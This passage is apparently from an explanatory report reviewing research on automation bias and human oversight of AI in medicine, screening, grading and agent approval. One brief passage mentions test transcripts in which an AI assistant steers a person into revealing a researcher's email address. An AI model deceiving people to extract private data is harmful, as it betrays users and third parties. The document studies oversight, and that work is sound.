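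Judging first did not help, as the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. In the last block, those who had judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the verdict first, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The change in the gap between the groups over the four blocks was statistically significant, but a gap of 12.5 points in one block, with 24 people in each group, would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that judging first brought no large benefit than that it did harm.

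### Why the physicians gave way

Physicians who believed the 96% figure had good reason to follow the AI. Suppose a physician working alone judges 75% of recordings correctly, the AI judges 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 27 of every 100 recordings, and the AI would be right on 24 of those 27. A physician who disagreed with the AI should therefore expect to be wrong 89% of the time.

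The same reasoning fails once the AI has deteriorated. When the AI is right only 60% of the time, the physician is right in two out of three disagreements. But physicians couldn't know this unless they knew the AI's accuracy had fallen, and the procedure never revealed the correct answers. Disagreements were the main clue, and they increased slowly. On the same assumptions, a physician would disagree with the AI about 3 times in the first ten recordings, 4 or 5 times in the next ten, and 5 times in the ten after that. Even an AI that still had its advertised accuracy would produce five or more disagreements in about 10% of sets of ten recordings.

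Missing the decline is harder to excuse in the last block. A physician would disagree with the AI seven or eight times out of ten, which would happen less than 1% of the time with a system that was right 96% of the time. The physicians who judged first were in the best position to notice, because they had committed to an answer before seeing each verdict. Yet only eight of those 24 reported a decline, even when asked.

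Instead, they seem to have doubted themselves. Among the physicians who judged first, confidence in their initial answers fell over the experiment although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% led physicians to question their own judgment rather than the AI. The researchers stress that confidence had clearly dropped by the third block, and trust in the system only by the fourth. But by the end, the two had fallen by similar amounts. Across both groups, average confidence in the final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust from 3.40 to 3.03.

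The 96% figure was also wrong for these recordings from the start, because half of them were normal. A system that detects 97% of abnormal sounds and correctly identifies 89% of normal ones would be right on 93% of such a set. This three-point difference is small compared with the later decline, but no one who had read only the 96% figure would have expected either.

### How far the result applies to a clinic

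Of the 48 participants described as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers found no effect of experience on the results, though an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of radiologists in which experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

Participants heard isolated recordings and couldn't examine or question a patient, which made oversight harder than it is in practice. A physician who hears no murmur but sees a breathless patient with swollen legs has other reasons to doubt an AI's "normal". But participants also had no other duties, and the AI's failure was easier to notice because its accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings. A real system might decline by a few points over a year, or fail only for one kind of patient.

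Every participant also went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline in accuracy with the AI, although the stable initial answers make this less likely. The last block combined verdicts that were always wrong with graphs that did not match the sound, so the experiment cannot show which of the two affected physicians more.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

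Heart-sound software gives a one-word result, but a chatbot can give reasons for its diagnosis, which a physician can check. In a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how physicians handle flawed chatbot advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

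The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

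Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who never looked at a recommendation can't have been misled by it, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

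How much this matters in practice depends on how often the advice is wrong. If each flawed case lowers the score by 28 points, errors in one case out of 20 would lower the average by 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 19 might easily outweigh that. Half of the recommendations given to one group in this trial were flawed, which made the effect easier to measure but doesn't indicate ChatGPT's usual error rate.

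Physicians in the trial were still open to automation bias after an AI course of this length. Awareness of the bias, which Article 14 requires providers to support, is therefore not enough protection on its own. Because the trial had no untrained group for comparison, it does not show whether the course reduced the bias.

### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information has this effect. If a respected colleague or a textbook suggested the wrong diagnosis, physicians' scores might fall just as much. If so, the trial measured how physicians respond to misleading advice in general, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

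The trial cannot rule out this objection, because all the flawed advice came from ChatGPT. To settle the matter, researchers could give physicians the same wrong diagnoses in the same words, and randomly attribute them to an AI system, a senior colleague or a reference work. They would also have to tell physicians that all the sources had been equally accurate. Otherwise, physicians might follow the AI more often because they believed it was more often right, which would be sensible rather than biased. If scores fell further when the advice was attributed to the AI, that would be evidence of automation bias, but if they fell equally for every source, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

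Such an experiment would also need a group with no advice. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with sound advice, so their 14-point difference combines the harm from flawed advice with any benefit from sound advice. An earlier trial suggests that the benefit may be small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the benefit were equally small for the physicians in Pakistan, most of the 14 points would be harm. But the two trials used different physicians and cases, and only the one in Pakistan required training in AI.

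The 2024 trial is also evidence of under-reliance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, so physicians with access to it could in principle have gained far more than they did. Unlike the physicians in Pakistan, who followed bad advice too often, those in this earlier trial apparently ignored good advice, and general warnings to trust AI less would make that problem worse.

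The heart-sound experiment did have an unaided comparison, and it shows that wrong verdicts can make people do worse than they would alone. But it, too, cannot show whether the "AI" label mattered, because no one heard the verdicts from a human adviser.

The best remedy depends on whether physicians would have believed a colleague just as readily, though this makes no difference to the patient. Telling physicians about automation bias addresses the right cause if they are especially deferential to machines. If they are equally open to any confident suggestion, it would be better to teach them to check a diagnosis against the evidence, whoever proposed it. Unlike a colleague, the same faulty AI model can also mislead physicians in many hospitals at once.

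The evidence of deference is weaker outside experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This counts against wholesale copying, but copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what the physicians would have written anyway. The comparison also can't show what physicians would do when the chatbot was wrong.

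### A traffic light beside the advice

After its first trial, Qazi's group tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The group gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups of physicians got the flawed advice, and one group also got a "nudge", a prompt that steers people's attention but leaves the choice to them.

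The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. It also gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, both based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Because every physician in the nudge group saw both the benchmark score and the traffic light, the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the combined effect. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so physicians can't use it to identify which three recommendations are wrong, and the 96% in the heart-sound experiment may even have encouraged deference. The traffic light points to particular cases, in effect giving the physician a second opinion. People who make their own judgment before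 seeing the AI's still lack that kind of help when the two disagree.

This second opinion can catch a mistake only if the other models don't make it too. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no special reason to repeat them. In ordinary use, models may share mistakes, for example because they learned from similar texts. The light would then be green for wrong advice, and physicians might become more confident in it. A test with ChatGPT's own errors would show how much of the 7.6 points remains.

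### When judging first helps

Medicine and aviation have long used cognitive forcing, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that require people to consider an alternative before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice and found that forcing people to think reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that people in that study tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

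Ghosh and colleagues tested another form of forcing in the summer of 2025, with less success. They had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or reorganizing the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before their final assessment, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button.

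The researchers recommend the exercise about assumptions because people who did it missed the fewest errors. However, their over-reliance was significantly lower only in comparison with the what-if group, which missed the most, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The ranking also reversed when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, with the odds of an accurate assessment less than half as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise. This reversal makes the result weak evidence for any particular design. Participants' impressions were no better a guide, since they found the what-if exercise more helpful.

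The three experiments tested different things under one name. Ghosh and colleagues interrupted people who had already read the AI's draft, so its approach may have shaped how they saw the task. In the heart-sound experiment, half the physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's verdict, which should make them less likely to adopt it uncritically. But they then had to choose between their own answer and one from a supposedly 96% accurate system, and the exercise gave them no new reason to prefer their own.

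Judging first is therefore most likely to help people who would otherwise not examine the case, because it makes them look at the evidence. It should also help when people's judgment is good compared with the AI's, and when they have a way to decide between two conflicting answers, such as a further test, a second reader or a well-founded traffic light. It can do little for someone who looks carefully, disagrees with the AI and then defers to it. If the AI is usually better than the person, anyone whom judging first teaches to insist on their own answer will become less accurate.

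It also takes time, because the physician decides twice. In a busy clinic, this leaves less time for other patients or makes the first judgment less thorough. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians who keep making their own diagnoses may keep their skills, but their experiment was too short to test this.

Written first judgments might be more useful to a hospital than to the physician who makes them. On the assumptions above, physicians would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 72 of 240 patients, and on about 108 if its accuracy fell to 60%. Chance would usually move the count by only about seven, so a hospital that pooled these records would have strong evidence of a change that an individual physician, with ten patients, could hardly detect. The hospital would then have reason to check a sample of cases against confirmed diagnoses, since the count would not show whether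 the AI or the physicians had become worse.

Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers monitor systems for shifts in how common a condition appears to be. Such monitoring would not have caught the failure in their own experiment, because the AI's false alarms roughly offset the murmurs it missed. The AI labelled six of the first ten recordings abnormal, then seven, six and five in the next three sets of ten. It misclassified every recording in the last set, but the share it labelled abnormal equalled the true share.

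## Breast screening in Sweden, and other ways to arrange human review

In the heart-sound and ChatGPT experiments, researchers planted errors to see whether physicians would catch them. A trial in Sweden's national breast screening program tested whether radiologists who work with AI find cancers as well as radiologists who don't, which is closer to what a hospital would want to know. From April 2021 to December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

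### One reader or two

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the arrangement in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report from 2023. A program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, and the AI score determined only whether a second one did too.

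The readers knew the program's score for each examination. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas. Readers first examined the images without these marks, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

This arrangement assigns a second reader to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In earlier studies of the same version of the program, 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening had found were in examinations with a score of 10. Among roughly the first 80,000 women in the trial, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group.

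### What the trial found

The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that came to light before the next round. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
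| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the AI group's higher detection did not come with more false alarms.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because the AI would save so much reading, the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper estimate of 18% is just within that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI can cut radiologists' reading by nearly half without many more interval cancers, but not that AI prevents them.

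The rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Groups this large should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably had counterparts in the standard group that went undiagnosed during the two years. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, its detection rate would have been 338/431, or 78%. Finding a cancer one round earlier can spare a woman a more advanced one later, but some of these cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Lång and colleagues name such overdiagnosis as a possible side effect to study.

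### Why the result carries over to use, and how far

If a hospital had only a benchmark score for Transpara, it would have to guess how many unusual images its own patients would produce and what its radiologists would do when the program was wrong. The Swedish trial removed the need for both guesses. Its images came from the women who turned up for screening, so it included women with implants or a history of breast cancer in the same proportions as routine screening does. Its readers were the radiologists who normally do this work, so the result measured the radiologists and the program together. If a low risk score from Transpara made a radiologist careless, the cancer that radiologist missed counted against the AI group.

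This advantage is limited to the trial's setting, which was one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Countries short of experienced radiologists have the most to gain from saving readings, but the result is also least certain there. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they cannot check whether the program worked worse for some groups. Even with such records, a group that made up 2% of the women would have contributed only about eight of the AI group's 420 cancers, too few for a reliable detection rate.

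A new version of the program or a new machine could also bring back the gap between test results and performance in use. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants continuous monitoring wherever AI-supported screening is introduced. Hospitals can't learn from the trial which parts of the arrangement they could safely leave out, because the women in the AI group got the risk scores, the marks and the special rule for the top 1% together.

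### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The radiologists may still have been prone to automation bias, even though the arrangement as a whole had good results. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

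| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated these mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may reflect harder images or the help that right suggestions gave. Comparing the rows is more informative. The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right would have missed this difference.

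Wrong suggestions can also change where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers.

These experiments are compatible with the Swedish trial. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and each suggestion was a finished rating. In the Swedish trial, Transpara gave a risk score, and readers looked at the images before they saw any marks. Some of the Swedish radiologists may well have missed a cancer because of a low score. The trial's results include any such missed cancers as well as the gains, and the gains were at least as large.

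### Pathologists who did better on average

A smaller experiment counted gains and losses separately. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers had trained the AI on only one of the three image collections, so it was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

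With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. But a pathologist often needs to know only whether a sample has enough tumor cells for a DNA test, and the researchers set that threshold at 25%. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. Of those moves, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a correct judgment into a wrong one.

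Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. That understates how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate when it could have, because the 560 include many estimates on which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, so some of the 38 would probably have gone from right to wrong without any AI. A group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how many.

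On average, the experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own (0.44 against 0.55). Two equally good, independent advisers would deserve about equal weight, so this is not a sign of blind trust. The countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. It did not make experts switch to the wrong side of the threshold more often, but when they did, their average error rose from 19 to 28 points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and experts overall were often reluctant to cross the threshold even when the AI was right.

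### Sending people only the doubtful items

In Sweden, a radiologist still read every mammogram. Another arrangement reduces human work by letting the AI handle most items alone and pass only those it is unsure about to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with GPT-5-mini and 420 people on questions about facts, long texts, science and deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for passing questions to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a small gain over the AI alone that could easily be due to chance.

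People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, which asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

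For the questions on which the AI was least confident, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Only part of that 61% is over-reliance, because one of the two suggestions could be right even when the AI's main answer was wrong. Of those who adopted a suggestion in these cases, 22% got the question right. People therefore accepted a wrong suggestion in roughly 48% of responses where the AI's own answer was wrong.

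| People's accuracy on the least confident questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

In the third condition, the AI split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, asked people for help with those it was unsure of, and combined the results into a final answer. People saw its proposed answers to the subtasks but not to the whole question. The suggestions had helped people a lot when the AI was right and little when it was wrong. This design avoided that imbalance, but only because it helped in neither case. The suggestions did better in both cases, although their advantage on the questions the AI got wrong could be due to chance.

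The subtasks helped with some kinds of question, such as those that require looking up several facts in turn, but not with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening in which the assistant might have a hidden aim, the AI produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the assistant had such an aim. Accuracy on long reading passages rose by 25 points, but people received only 0.5% of those subtasks, so the AI did nearly all of that work itself.

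Xu and colleagues also found hints of a better way to divide the work. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an assistant was steering someone into giving away a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. Each kind of case could go to whichever of the two handles it better, without relying on the AI's confidence. However, the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, in a small number of transcripts, and all their participants were laypeople, so experts might add more.

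### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Another design checks the input instead of the answer. If an image is unlike anything in a model's training data, a detector can warn the user or withhold the diagnosis. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), Park, Awadalla and colleagues tested several such detectors on models for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease.

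One of them uses the Mahalanobis distance. Before a model picks an answer, it turns the input into a list of numbers called features. For each category, the detector stores the average features of the training examples, μ, and a table of how the features vary and move together, Σ. The squared distance of a new input *x* with features *f*(*x*) is

(*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ).

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 10, and a new image differs from the average by 6 on the first and 10 on the second. Its squared distance is (6/2)² + (10/10)², or 10. The first feature contributes 9 of the 10 because training examples rarely differ that much from the average on it. The detector measures the distance to the nearest category at several stages of the model's processing and combines these distances into a score. It flags an input whose score passes a threshold that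 95% of familiar inputs do not pass.

A warning was needed because the skin model was right on 92% of images from its own collection but 74% of images from another, and it classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all the faces, while a method that used only the model's final output flagged none.

On two of the three models, the detector did much worse on inputs that were only slightly unfamiliar. It flagged 10% of the skin images from the other collection, hardly more than the 5% of familiar images that it flags by design. It flagged 46% of the lung sounds from a different stethoscope, while the model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%. These weaknesses matter because a user can see without help that a face is not a close-up of a mole, but it is harder to tell that an ordinary-looking image came from another clinic's camera. On the third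 model, for Parkinson's disease, the detector flagged 98% of the similar-looking recordings.

Park and colleagues then turned the distance into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 people recruited online, along with simulated diagnoses. High scores increased people's trust in a result, and low scores reduced it. The scores had a weaker effect on whether people would base a medical decision on the result. Afterwards, participants could tell moderately well which new examples would be familiar to the model. This is encouraging, given that Chiang and Yin's participants had relied on a model more when inputs were unfamiliar. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the name "confidence score" is easy to misunderstand. A familiar image nearly always scores above 90, which means that the model has seen similar images, not that its diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right.

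### The same wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

All these designs assume that people treat advice differently when it comes from an AI. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu doubted this, since physicians might follow a colleague's wrong diagnosis just as readily. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran the kind of experiment that could test this objection, with teachers instead of physicians.

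The 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. For half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

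When the grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final grades were about 1.6 points from the fair one on average, compared with 1.4 when they thought the 5 came from a colleague. In the paper's statistical model, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result.

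The objection still partly holds. A teacher who left the harsh grade alone would have been 3 points off. Teachers who thought it came from a colleague corrected only a little over half of that error, which left them 1.4 points off. The extra 0.2 or 0.3 points for the AI label is small by comparison. Some of the 1.4 points may not be deference, since no group graded without a suggestion, and a teacher might give partial credit or mark strictly anyway.

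Goulas and colleagues attribute over half the effect of the label to teachers' belief that the AI was able and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers on average rated the grader less favorably when they thought it was an AI. The researchers randomized the label but not the teachers' opinions, so the experiment provides much stronger evidence that the label mattered than it does about why. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, for a charitable donation of 50 cents, and no real student's marks depended on it.

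### Approving what an agent does

The reviewers in these studies judged one image, answer or grade at a time. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, give a reviewer much more to follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing agents' work weakens the abilities people need to review it.

People who use an agent must approve its actions on top of their own work, often while it is running. The agent adds to its record of plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read. After many requests, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who spent 30 seconds on each request would spend 50 minutes a day reviewing them and would catch one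 harmful request every ten days on average. Most days would have no harmful requests, so approving without reading would seem like the better policy.

Cancers were also rare in the Swedish trial, affecting fewer than one in 100 women. But reading mammograms is a radiologist's main task, every examination has the same few views, and later diagnoses show which cancers the radiologists missed. By contrast, a user who approves an agent's change to a file may never learn that the change was a mistake.

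Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that develops more slowly, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers can use people's responses to train later systems, so if tired users approve bad actions, the next agent could learn that those actions are acceptable.

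The paper recommends that developers build in pauses at important points and design screens that help users keep track of what the agent is doing, or catch up after their attention has lapsed. It also recommends that organizations using agents teach staff to recognize fatigue, rotate reviewers, and make sure reviewers keep practicing the work itself.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so these proposals rest mainly on research into older kinds of automation and how people use computers. The evidence for its diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for its remedies. Pauses are a form of cognitive forcing, which has worked in some experiments and not in others. Teaching the physicians in Pakistan about a bias did not protect them from flawed advice, although their course was not about fatigue. Rotation would add work that the Swedish arrangement did not require, because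 a reviewer who takes over halfway through an agent's task must first find out what the agent has already done.

Studies of people who oversee agents have only begun to fill this gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, notes that most earlier research on oversight either used artificial checking tasks or was largely conceptual. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) concentrates on one part of the job, how people locate and define an agent's errors. To find out whether pauses or rotation work, a company could randomly assign its teams to different review arrangements, as the Swedish trial did with women. It would then have to recheck a sample of approved actions to count the mistakes.
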